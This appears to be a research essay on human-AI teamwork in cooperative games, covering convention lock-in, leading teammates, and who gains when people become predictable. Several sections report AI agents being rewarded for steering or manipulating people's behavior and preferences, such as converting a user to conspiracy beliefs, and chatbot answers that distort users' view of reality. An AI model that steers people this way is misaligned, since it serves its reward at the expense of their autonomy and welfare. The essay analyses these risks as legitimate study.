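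Training on single games isn't a complete safeguard either. Suppose a company tests several versions of an agent, leaves each with the same households for a month, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each version may have learned only from single games, but choosing this way still rewards changes in the households' habits that build up over the month. Giving each version new partners after every game would work like context swapping, as long as the partners didn't pass their habits on to one another.

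Steering people can also make what an agent learns about them less reliable. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a predictor works for new people when its predictions change behavior, and finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the sample fulfill the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. An agent whose regular partners have learned to walk clockwise around it could wrongly conclude that everyone does, and collide with a newcomer.

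### People who think an AI can predict them

People may also change their choices because they believe an AI can predict them, even if the AI has no incentive to influence them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies based on Newcomb's paradox. In the main version, Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. No real prediction took place, and participants were not told how accurate the AI was.

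| Study | People | Setting | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI or random wheel | 41% with the AI, 26% with the wheel |
| 2 | 601 | AI or random generator, with or without prior interaction | 42% and 45% with the AI, 15.3% with the generator |
| 3 | 303 | Imagined choices about a job interview, a phone plan and freelance work | 26.7% with an AI, 36.6% with a human expert, 10.6% with no prediction |
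| 4 | 201 | Five rounds with feedback, and an AI that always made the same prediction | 30.6% in the last round when the AI always predicted "both boxes" |

Across the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39. About 43 percent of participants in the AI conditions took only Box B, and each gave up $1 by doing so. Compared with a group in which everyone takes both boxes, average earnings in those conditions were 10.7 percent lower if Box B was full (when taking both paid $4) and 42.9 percent lower if it was empty (when taking both paid $1). These figures overstate the AI's effect because some people also took only Box B when a random device filled it.

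In the fourth study, the AI's average accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came mainly from people who faced an AI that always predicted "both boxes." Box B was always empty for them, so they had an ordinary reason to start taking both. Ordinary learning is a weaker explanation for the other group, who kept finding $3 in Box B. They could have earned a dollar more by taking both boxes, but the share who took only Box B stayed about the same.

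These studies provide only indirect evidence about cooperative play. Naito and Shirado note that the task had no strategic interaction and that the AI shared none of the participants' earnings. In the kitchen, doing what the agent expects is often the right choice. The AI also did not make choices less varied across the group. In the second study, the split between one box and two had an entropy of about 0.99 bits with the AI and 0.62 with the random generator. Most participants chose only once, so these figures don't measure how variable any individual was. The experiments do show that a belief about an AI can lead people to act against their own interest without pressure from the AI.

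### From users to teammates

A recommender is rewarded for clicks whether or not the user benefits, but a human teammate shares the joint reward. If that reward included everything the person cared about, an agent could gain from making them more predictable only when they gained too, and critics would have little to object to. To extend Russell's argument to teammates, critics have to identify something the person values that the joint reward leaves out.

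In a kitchen, for example, the person may be tired of always carrying the plates, or may want to learn by trying new ways of working. If neither counts toward the score, one extra soup can be enough for training to favor a fixed routine, however much the person dislikes it. In some cases the person may lose more than the pair gains, but the agent's training doesn't reward it for checking.

In Russell's argument, a recommender has to change what people want, but a teammate can gain from a change in behavior alone. The argument is therefore easier to apply to teammates. For example, when people in Overcooked gave way to an agent that kept colliding with them, their preferences didn't have to change. But a recommender selects much of what its user sees, while a player in Overcooked can watch the whole kitchen and refuse to cooperate with an annoying agent. How much an agent can steer a person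 therefore depends on the task and on how easily the person can leave.

One remedy is to add the person's preferences to the reward, for example by asking them to rate every game. The agent then earns less reward if it forces a routine on them that they dislike, but it can also earn more by changing their preferences.

### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem formally. Their group includes Russell and the lead author of the 2019 Overcooked study. In an ordinary decision problem, the reward function stays fixed. In their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, it depends on θ, which stands for everything that affects the person's judgment, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action a can change both the situation s and the person:

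(s′, θ′) ~ T( · | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the person may judge the same action differently before and after θ changes. If no single policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have, mathematics alone can't identify the right policy, because someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, so every later one scores 100. If each step is scored using Bob's preferences at the time, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three, so an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If every step is scored using his final preferences, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. If every step is scored using his initial preferences,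 the agent leaves him alone unless he started out as a believer. In that case, it keeps him one and tries to convert him back if he ever changes his mind.

An agent that sticks to a person's initial preferences can also make that person miserable. Derek, for example, wants most of all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. The agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

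Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgment counts.

| Rule | What judges the agent's actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each moment | Favors making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | Preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Initial | Preferences at the start | Can entrench them, or leave the person unhappy later |
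| Natural shifts | Preferences the person would have had without the AI | Rules out better preferences that the AI could help them reach, and can still favor unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current preferences, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Current preferences, one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still favor unwanted influence |
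| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Requires someone to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could have, none of which may rate the AI as worse than inaction | May permit only inaction |

Shortening the agent's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or brings reward late, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it can also hide later harms. For instance, clickbait gets clicks now and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. Lengthening the horizon is also dangerous when the agent can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the original person ever could, an agent that follows the real-time rule will change them, provided its horizon is long enough.

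A kitchen agent that relies on the person's ratings could meet this condition. Someone who enjoys variety may rate a fixed routine badly in the first week but highly after a year, once they have come to like it. The ratings over the year could then favor the routine, even though the person would have rejected it at the start. The ratings can't show whether the agent manipulated the person or the person acquired a taste for the routine.

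Russell has suggested that machines should also learn people's meta-preferences, which he describes in Quanta Magazine as preferences about which kinds of preference change are acceptable. A sensible precaution would be to ask a cook in the first week whether they would mind coming to like a routine. But θ covers everything that affects a person's judgment, so an agent might be able to influence meta-preferences too.

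### Changed behavior and lost control

Almost any useful technology changes what people do, so a change in behavior isn't enough to show harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offers a way to distinguish harmful changes. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS has changed their behavior and lost a skill, but isn't disempowered in this sense. Deferring to someone else's judgment isn't always disempowering either.

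By this standard, a cook who starts walking clockwise because the agent does has lost nothing important if either direction suits them. A cook who stops reading the order slips because the agent's behavior has wrongly convinced them that the slips don't matter has lost some control, because they no longer respond to information they would want to act on. Both changes make the cook more predictable, and an agent that gained equally from both would have no reason to avoid the second.

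Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Most of their measures concern the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, as when the chatbot confirmed someone's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. For example, users in 0.018 percent of conversations showed signs of having acted against their own values, and some regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them.

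In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The researchers also tested a model they had trained to judge whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and found that it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Users' ratings are one way to add human preferences to a reward, so these results suggest that such a reward can miss, or even favor, a loss of control. The study doesn't measure whether people became more predictable, and users who choose to rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to the chatbot.

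## When a pair gets stuck in a worse convention

A partner whose behavior never changes is easy to work with, but if neither agent changes, the pair can keep using a poor convention indefinitely. An agent that gets its partner to settle into fixed behavior early may therefore lose reward later, if this keeps the pair from finding a better convention or switching to one they already know about.

In the one-move kitchen game, a pair that always goes counterclockwise scores 6 points a round, although it would score 10 if both went clockwise. The partners share every point, so both would gain from the change, but neither can make it alone. They are locked in if they keep going counterclockwise because changing would lose them too many points in the short run.

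### How lock-in builds up

Suppose two partners happen to both take the counterclockwise route in their first few rounds. If each expects the other to take it nine times out of ten, each can expect to earn an average of 5.4 points by going counterclockwise and 1 point by going clockwise. Both go counterclockwise again, and their success makes each more confident that the other will keep taking that route.

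As the partners grow surer of their convention, they try the clockwise route less often. It succeeds only if both take it in the same round. If each independently tries it in one round out of 10, they both take it once in 100 rounds on average. At one round out of 100, that falls to once in 10,000. Every other attempt ends in a collision, so a partner who doesn't yet know what the clockwise route is worth sees mostly evidence against it.

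Leaving the worse convention also takes more collisions the longer the pair has followed it, if the person responds to how often the agent has taken each route so far, as in fictitious play. With these payoffs, the person changes direction once the agent has gone clockwise in more than three eighths of all rounds. After 10 counterclockwise rounds, the agent has to collide with the person 7 times before that happens. After 100, it has to collide 61 times.

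People may also keep a convention for reasons unrelated to their partners. *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions* (Gautheron, 2025) separates the benefit of matching other people from the effort of switching, which exists even for someone who works alone. The paper studies a choice between two sign conventions in relativity theory, which lead to identical predictions and on which physicists have never agreed. Physicists tend to keep their preferred sign in the papers they write alone, whatever the research area. Neither sign is worse overall, so this isn't lock-in, but it suggests that an agent may have to overcome a person's habits as well as their doubts about what the agent will do next.

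### When switching pays

Suppose that the pair would score 0 for four rounds while it changes direction. If n rounds remain, staying earns 6n points and switching earns 10(n − 4). Switching therefore pays if

10(n − 4) > 6n

which holds when n is greater than 10. With exactly 10 rounds left, both choices earn 60 points. Each further lost round raises the threshold by 2.5 rounds, so a change that takes 61 collisions pays only if at least 153 rounds remain.

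In an endless game, whether switching is better depends on the discount factor γ, the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later. Staying is worth 6/(1 − γ), and switching is worth 10γ⁴/(1 − γ) because the higher scores begin four rounds later. Switching is therefore better if γ⁴ is greater than 0.6, which requires γ to be above about 0.88.

The agent usually doesn't know whether the person will follow. Suppose it tries for four rounds and then returns to the old route if the person hasn't moved. If the person follows with probability s, the attempt pays on average when

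n > 4 + 6/s

The less likely the person is to follow the agent to a better convention, the more rounds the pair must have left for the attempt to be worthwhile. The threshold is 10 rounds if the person is certain to follow, 16 if the chance is one half, and 28 if it is one quarter.

An agent that trains in games of ten rounds or fewer never gains by switching to a better convention, so it learns to stay with the worse one, and it may keep doing so when it later works with the same person for months. Discounting can have the same effect. A common discount factor is 0.99 per time step, which seems high, but an Overcooked game lasts 400 steps, and 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is only about 0.02, so a reward at the end of the game counts for about 2% of an immediate one. If changing a convention took four whole games, the agent would need a discount factor of about 0.9997 per step for the change to look worthwhile.

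A stability reward makes this problem only slightly worse. With β at 0.5, the method of Wang and colleagues would deduct half a point from the agent if the person changed direction once. The pair would still need 11 remaining rounds to benefit from the change, the same number as without the reward. The reward can do more harm earlier, while the pair is still settling on a route.

### Leading a teammate who responds

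An agent that knows how its partner will respond can plan how to leave a poor convention while losing as little reward as possible. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies a leader and a teammate who play the same game repeatedly and receive the same payoff as each other. The teammate remembers the leader's last few actions, assumes the leader will keep choosing each action with the same frequency, and plays the best response. With probability ε, the teammate acts at random instead. The leader knows the payoffs, the length of the teammate's memory and the value of ε.

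Their main example gives each player three actions.

| | Teammate plays b0 | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays a1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays a2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has settled on a0 and b0, which earn 25. The teammate may not know all the payoffs, or may not trust the leader to do its part in the best joint action, which earns 40. If the teammate always played b0, the leader could earn at most 25, but an adaptive teammate lets the leader move the pair away from this convention.

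Suppose the teammate remembers one action and never acts at random. The leader can jump straight to a2, which earns 0 once and 40 from then on, or go through a1, which earns 10 and then 33 before the pair reaches 40. Stone and colleagues define the cost of a path as its total shortfall from 40, including the 15 points missing in the starting round. The jump has a cost of 15 + 40 = 55, and the gradual path has a cost of 15 + 30 + 7 = 52. The gradual path takes one round longer but has a lower cost because it avoids pairing a2 with the teammate's original action, which earns 0.

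A teammate that remembers three actions takes longer to switch. The leader now has to play a2 twice for zero reward before the teammate moves, so the jump loses 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual path, the leader has to play a1 twice and then a2 three times, which loses 15 + 60 + 21 = 96. (The paper gives 106, but it counts the starting round there as a loss of 25 instead of 15.) The jump now loses slightly less. On either path, the pair has earned more in total than it would have by staying at 25 by the third round after leaving if the teammate remembers one action, and by the sixth if it remembers three.

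In the kitchen, a person who remembers the agent's last ten moves would change direction after the agent moves clockwise four times, which matches the four lost rounds in the switching calculation. Because the person's memory is limited, four collisions are enough to make them switch, whether the pair has gone counterclockwise for 10 rounds or for 1,000.

A teammate's randomness can change which joint action the leader should aim for. Suppose each agent has four actions, and the best joint action earns 100 while another earns 99. The leader's action in the second is safer if the teammate does something unexpected, because it averages 86.75 across the teammate's four actions, compared with 84.5 for the leader's action in the first. The leader should therefore aim for 100 if the teammate acts at random less than about 31 percent of the time, and for 99 if it does so more often. A very erratic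 teammate makes the best convention less worth aiming for, which supports the view that variability lowers joint reward.

Gradual paths matter more when players have more actions to choose from. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of each size, with a teammate that remembered one action. When each player had three actions, a gradual path beat the jump from at least one starting point in only 44 games. With ten actions each, this happened in 928 games. Longer memories make the best path much harder to find. In 30 seconds, the researchers' program could solve games with 60 actions per player if the teammate remembered one action, but only games with four actions per player if it remembered five.

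With a single teammate that always plays its best response, the agent can reach the best joint action by repeating its own part until the teammate's memory contains nothing else. This can fail in larger teams, because the teammates also respond to one another. Suppose three cooks score 10 if they all go clockwise, 6 if they all go counterclockwise, 3 if only one goes clockwise, and 0 if only one goes counterclockwise. All three are going counterclockwise when one of them, the agent, switches to clockwise. Each of the other two now sees one partner going each way, and expects the team to score 3 if it stays and 0 if it follows the agent. Both therefore stay, and the team scores 3 a round for as long as the agent persists. The agent can do no better than switch back and score 6, even though its teammates are responsive and everyone would gain if all three went clockwise.

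### Training an agent to probe

An agent rarely knows how a new partner will respond, so it has to find out by trying. Training with fixed partners doesn't teach it to do this, so *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) adds training partners that can follow the agent to some conventions but not others.

Their method has four steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents in self-play from different random starting points. Each ends up with one fixed convention.
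2. Pair every agent with every other, and group the agents that score similarly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train a second set of partners, each as a best response to agents from at least two groups but never from all of them.
4. Train the final agent with both sets of partners.

The final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has. It would lose reward by always following its partner's convention when the partner could have moved to a better one, but insisting on the best convention fails with partners who can't use it. It therefore learns to try a better convention for a few rounds and give up if the partner doesn't respond.

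Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three tasks. In the first, two players try to choose the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, they meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they build an object in one of five ways. The table gives scores when every convention has a different value, as a percentage of the task's full range. Even perfect play would score below 100, because many partners can't follow the best convention.

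| Task | Partners | Best rival | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Adaptable | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptable | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Building an object | Adaptable | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The researchers report that, when conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 percent with adaptable partners and loses up to 5 percent with fixed ones. But the loss can be somewhat larger. When only some of the ways to build the object differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, compared with 81.3 for the best rival.

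ConventionPlay tries alternatives to its partner's action, which explains both the gain and the loss. When a fixed partner was committed to the worst of the eight actions, most rivals matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six of the game's 20 rounds. In another test, adaptable partners stopped adapting after a set number of rounds, and ConventionPlay's advantage grew as that number increased.

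The largest gain came in the building task, where the rival agents did badly because each partner kept waiting for the other to commit. An agent that went first would have solved much of that problem even if all five ways of building the object had been equally good, so the gain is not clear evidence that pairs escaped a worse convention.

An agent also can't lead a partner to a convention it has hardly met in training, and self-play tends to find some conventions more easily than others. Sriraman and colleagues showed this in a matching game with four equally valuable conventions, one of which allowed six compatible actions while two allowed only one. The convention with six compatible actions dominated among the training partners. Giving each convention equal weight raised the trained agent's score by up to 40 percent. In these experiments, the researchers gave the method the number of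 conventions in each task, and all the partners were programs.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar training method in Overcooked and tests it with people. The kitchen offers three salads, and each needs one ingredient from each cook, so the partners have to choose the same salad without talking. The researchers first train adaptable partners with fixed ones, then freeze the adaptable partners and train the final agent with them.

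The adaptable partners learned to wait, committing to a salad after their fixed partner in 85.5 percent of games. The final agent trained with partners that wait and learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6 percent of games, and when it did, the partner followed its recipe 84 percent of the time. The agent succeeded in 82 percent of games with adaptable partners it had not played with before, compared with 63 percent for the same kind of network trained only with fixed partners.

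When each partner could make only some of the salads, the agent learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched to one the partner could use in 61 percent of games. Only 21 percent of the games with a switch ended in success, but none succeeded when the agent didn't switch.

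In the study with people, 25 participants played ten games with each of two agents. They delivered a salad in 79.6 percent of games with NestRL and in 52.0 percent with PACE, the strongest competing method. The success rate with NestRL rose over each set of five games, while the rate with PACE stayed flat. This is good evidence that an agent that leads can help a person reach agreement. But Biswas and colleagues measured whether the pair delivered a dish, and a pair can do that without leaving a worse convention for a better one. Leading early could even make a pair more likely to get stuck, since whatever the agent picks first tends to become the pair's habit.

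### Scores that depend on one partner

A high score in a settled pair may come from skills that would work with anyone, or from habits that fit only one partner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, separate the two by swapping partners. They save the agent and its partner before and after training, and score all four combinations. J₀₀ is the score when neither has trained, J₁₀ when only the agent has, J₀₁ when only the partner has, and J₁₁ when both have. The pair's improvement is then

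J₁₁ − J₀₀ = (J₁₀ − J₀₀) + (J₀₁ − J₀₀) + (J₁₁ − J₁₀ − J₀₁ + J₀₀)

The three terms measure what the agent's training adds with an untrained partner, what the partner's training adds with an untrained agent, and the further effect of training both. In one navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.066 during training. But when the partner was untrained, the pair scored 0.119 lower with the trained agent than with the untrained one. All of the improvement therefore came from the partner's training or from the further effect of training both.

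In Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, scored 18.49 with their training partners and 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. When playing with unfamiliar partners, the two players collided or blocked each other in 28.13 percent of time steps. Agents trained with Disco103, a learning rule produced by machine learning, scored 2.81 with their training partners but 9.96 with unfamiliar ones, colliding or blocking each other in 12.77 percent of time steps.

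Luo and Li attribute MAPPO's fall to rigid conventions, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the trained agents got in their partners' way. Before training, the MAPPO agents scored about 12.8 with the same ten partners, so training made them worse with unfamiliar partners. The score fell most with partners that followed a competent script, from about 63 to 11.5. A scripted cook can apparently deliver soups by itself if the other player doesn't interfere. Disco103 may have kept more of its score partly because it had learned less.

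The fall didn't require mutual adaptation either. The MAPPO agents lost 9.2 points with unfamiliar partners when their training partner learned from separate games and so did not adjust to them, compared with 9.8 when both adjusted. In navigation, however, Disco103 agents that had trained for a long time completed the task with unfamiliar partners in 56.25 percent of games if their training partner had not adjusted to them, and in 46.09 percent if it had.

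The Overcooked comparison covers only one kitchen, Cramped Room, and only artificial partners. Four of the ten partners had learned by imitation, four by reinforcement learning, and two followed scripts. The MAPPO agents also played poorly. Their score of 18.49 is less than one soup per game, and more than half of their games with their own partners ended without a delivery. Gessler and colleagues' much stronger agents scored almost as well with unfamiliar partners in the same kitchen, so the drop may disappear when agents train longer or with a better setup.

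Biswas and colleagues provide clearer evidence of private habits. Agents that learned together in the salad kitchen succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only 18.75 percent of games with partners from other training runs. They often failed even when both had settled on the same salad. For agents that had trained with frozen partners, success rates fell by only 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners.

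A convention that fails with a stranger is private, but not necessarily worse than another the pair could have used. A private convention does make it harder to leave a partner, because someone who has learned habits that work with only one agent must start again with the next. They may therefore stay with a mediocre partner.

### Does noise free a stuck pair?

If steady behavior can keep partners in a worse convention, a little variability might help them leave it. The best-known evidence comes from groups. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports an experiment in which 4,000 people played a game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player tried to pick a color that none of their neighbors had, and some networks included three bots. Bots that acted slightly at random and held central positions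 cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent. They helped most with hard problems, and they also changed how the people played with one another.

Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems*, show how such a group gets stuck. Suppose there are two colors, and two neighbors have both chosen red. Each has two other neighbors, all blue. If either red player changed to blue, that player would clash with two neighbors instead of one. Both therefore stay red, although the group could solve the problem if several players changed.

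The smallest network in which this can happen has six players. If all six start with random colors and always try to reduce their own clashes, they get stuck with probability 29/120, or about 24 percent. If a share ρ of players sometimes choose at random, the probability falls to about

(29/120)(1 − ρ)⁶

With ρ at 0.15, the share that three bots make up in a network of 20, this is about 9 percent.

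In Jones and colleagues' simulations, groups stayed stuck with too little randomness and never settled on a solution with too much. In densely connected networks, players who acted at random regardless of the situation only hindered their groups. The most effective rule had players act at random only when they had a clash and no neighbor had recently changed color. When nearly everyone followed this rule, groups almost always found a solution.

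In their review *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) conclude that simple, noisy bots may help a group that is stuck on a poor solution. They also describe a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behavior adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than all-human or all-bot groups. In a commentary on the 2017 experiment, the economist Gächter suggests using the same approach to find how much noise to add, and where, for different networks and incentives.

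These results don't carry over directly to pairs, which have no third player to get in the way. Two players in the color game can't get stuck, because if they clash, either one can fix it by changing color. In a group, a player's other neighbors can keep it from changing, just as the two cooks in the team of three kept each other from switching routes. If one of those cooks had gone clockwise by accident and the other had responded before the first turned back, all three could have ended up on the better route.

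A pair in the kitchen is stuck for a different reason. Both partners are doing reasonably well, and one unexpected move isn't enough to change what the other expects. The agent can usually get the pair out while losing far fewer points if it repeats the new move deliberately than if it makes it at random. Suppose a person remembers the last ten moves and follows only if at least four of them were clockwise. If the agent goes clockwise at random in one round out of ten, it loses an average of 0.6 points a round, and the chance of four or more such moves in any ten rounds is only 1.3 percent. If it deliberately goes clockwise four times in a row, it loses 24 points once, and the person follows.

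The person's variability can still be useful. Someone who occasionally goes clockwise shows the agent that they know the route and are willing to take it, which raises the agent's estimate of s and makes trying to switch more attractive. An agent that has trained the person to stop doing this no longer gets that information and would have to risk four collisions to learn it.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

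To test whether human-agent pairs get locked into a worse convention, researchers need pairs that have settled on it without choosing it over the better one. They could block the clockwise route at the start of a session, let each person and agent get used to going counterclockwise for 6 points, and then open the clockwise route, which earns 10. The blocked phase could last 5, 20 or 80 rounds, and the researchers could tell people how many rounds remained after it (8, 20 or 60).

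Once the route opened, each person would continue with one of four agents, assigned at random:

- a steady agent that always goes counterclockwise
- an adaptive agent that follows whatever the person has been doing
- a noisy agent that goes clockwise at random in one round out of ten
- a leading agent that goes clockwise several times in a row and turns back if the person doesn't follow

The main measure would be the total score after the route opened, including every round lost to collisions. A control group in which both routes were worth 6 would show how much the agent's attempts to lead lower the score when switching routes gains nothing. The researchers should also ask people whether they wanted to change, because the agent can also lead them to a route they dislike.

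At the end, each person would play a few rounds with an unfamiliar agent, and each agent with an unfamiliar person. Luo and Li's partner swap could then show how much of the improvement remains with a new partner. For the human half of the comparison, the researchers would need people who had not yet played, since they can't restore a person to an earlier state.

According to the switching sum, leading raises the joint reward with 8 rounds left only if the person follows within 3 collisions. The limit is 7 collisions with 20 rounds left and 23 with 60 left. If people need more collisions before they follow when the blocked phase has been longer, then steadiness makes a convention harder to leave, and an agent that settles its partner early should lose reward later. If people with the adaptive agent instead change direction soon after the route opens, however long they have gone the other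 way, then settling a partner loses little reward as long as the agent is ready to follow.

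## Who pays when a human becomes more predictable

The joint reward counts only soups, so a pair can abandon a poor convention and raise its score while the person ends up worse off. To see who gains when a person becomes more predictable, researchers have to measure the person's gains and losses separately.

### An accounting rule

Call the joint reward J. The person's private benefit, B, is whatever they gain or lose that the joint reward leaves out, such as enjoyment, practice at a new skill or having their own way. Adjusting also has a cost, C, which covers the effort and mistakes of learning to act differently. The change in the person's welfare is then

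ΔW = ΔJ + ΔB − C

where Δ means the change from before to after. An agent trained only on joint reward responds to the first term and ignores the other two.

| Case | Joint reward | Private benefit | Cost of adjusting | Agent records | Person's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person settles on one route | From 5 to 9 | No change | 0.5 | +4 | +3.5 |
| Person gives up a role they like | From 8 to 9 | −3 | 0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

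In the first case, the person used to vary their route for no particular reason, and keeping to one route only takes some attention at the start, so both sides gain. In the second case, the pair was already doing well, and the last point comes from having the person always fetch plates instead of choosing their own work. The agent records a gain of 1, while the person loses 2.5.

The person ends up worse off whenever the joint score rises by less than their private loss plus the burden of adjusting, a total of 3.5 in the second case. This is more likely in a pair that already works well, because it has little joint reward left to gain, while the person may have as much to lose as anyone else.

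The result also depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose the figures are points per game, except that the loss from adjusting occurs only once. After n games, the person is 4n − 0.5 points ahead in the first case and 2n + 0.5 points behind in the second. If the person in the second case missed their old role for only one game, their total would be n − 3.5, which puts them ahead from the fourth game on. But if they stopped missing it because the agent had changed their preferences, someone still has to decide whether their old or new preferences count.

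The rule assumes that the person values a joint point as much as the agent does. If the person values it at k points instead, the first term becomes kΔJ. A cook on a fixed wage may care little about extra soups, and would lose even in the first case if k were below 0.125.

### People who steady themselves

People often make themselves predictable without any agent pushing them to, which is good evidence that both sides can gain. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), Vesper and colleagues asked pairs to coordinate key presses in a two-choice reaction task, either at the same moment or in close succession. Participants varied their timing less than when doing the task alone, and the less their timing varied, the better the pair coordinated. This link disappeared when two people worked side by side on independent tasks, so another person's presence alone doesn't explain it.

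People also stop being predictable when it no longer helps them. In *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017), Glover and Dixon had one person press a key and a second person respond as fast as possible. When the first person was trying to help, their timing was much more predictable than when they were trying to slow the second person down, and the second person responded faster. Another experiment replaced the first person with a drawing of a hand. Predictable timing had a similar effect on the second person's speed, so subtle signals between the two people can't explain the result.

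Under the accounting rule, these cases are like the first one. The participants wanted to coordinate and had no obvious reason to prefer irregular key presses, so their private loss was probably close to zero, although neither experiment measured the effort of keeping a steady rhythm.

Pairs that can talk have less need to be predictable. Woźniak and Knoblich (2022), in *Communication and action predictability*, had pairs play a cooperative form of rock-paper-scissors in which both players scored if they made the same choice. On every trial, the computer independently blocked one option for each player, and neither could see which option was blocked for the other. Each of the three experiments had 20 pairs, who played 12 blocks of 18 trials.

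A silent pair does best to agree on a first choice and a backup, such as rock whenever it is available and paper otherwise. Each player then chooses rock two thirds of the time and paper one third, so they match with probability

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

or 10 trials out of 18. Random choices would match on 6. The silent pairs in the first experiment averaged about 7, and the best pair averaged 9.5. Three quarters of the participants reported trying some version of the first-choice strategy, but many pairs never agreed on the backup.

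In the second experiment, each player could send one signal before choosing. Nine pairs worked out a code, such as signaling whenever paper was available, and averaged 10.3 matches. The other 11 pairs stayed at about 6 matches. Players who sent more informative signals also made more predictable choices.

In the third experiment, players could speak freely, and all but one pair came close to a perfect score. Their choices became even less predictable than when they competed. Players with more predictable choices had won more often in the silent experiment, but they won less often when players could speak.

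This doesn't show that people dislike being predictable. Two players who can talk will always find an option that is open to both, but that option changes from trial to trial. Even if they followed a fixed order, choosing rock whenever both could, otherwise paper, and otherwise scissors, they would pick the three options on 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 of trials. Their choices would then have 1.53 bits of entropy, close to the maximum of 1.58, while a silent pair using the best strategy has only 0.92 bits. Most of the extra variability therefore comes from using what each player knows.

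One of the speaking pairs also shows why the less informed partner needs to be able to answer. For the first six blocks, only one player announced a choice, and the pair matched on 70 percent of trials. This is close to the two thirds expected from one-way announcements, since the computer blocks the announced option for the other player on one trial in three. After the two discussed the problem, they matched on 99 percent. An agent that announces its plan but can't change it when the person objects would leave the person with the same difficulty.

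People also perform worse when their partner's movements vary more, and prediction may not remove all of this effect. In the elastic-band experiments by Sabu and colleagues, a predictable order of movements removed the difference in accuracy between people with more and less variable partners. But people with the more variable partner still hit their targets further apart in time from that partner, by an average of 107 milliseconds compared with 101. In a third experiment, where participants could predict how hard the band would pull but not in which direction, the gaps were 102 and 97 milliseconds. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the earlier, significant one, so the experiment gives little reason to think that partial predictability removed the timing difference.

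A varied partner can also be good practice. Participants with the more variable partner were slightly more accurate on strong pulls than on weak ones when the pulls came in a predictable order, but less accurate on strong pulls when the order was unpredictable. Sabu and colleagues suggest that predictable variety taught people a more flexible way of moving, though the correlations were weak and the researchers didn't test participants with a new partner afterwards. They also describe earlier work in which people learned a movement faster if their early attempts varied more in ways relevant to the task. An agent that holds a beginner to one routine may therefore cause the beginner to learn less, and the score won't reflect that personal loss for some time.

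### Teaching people to fit an algorithm

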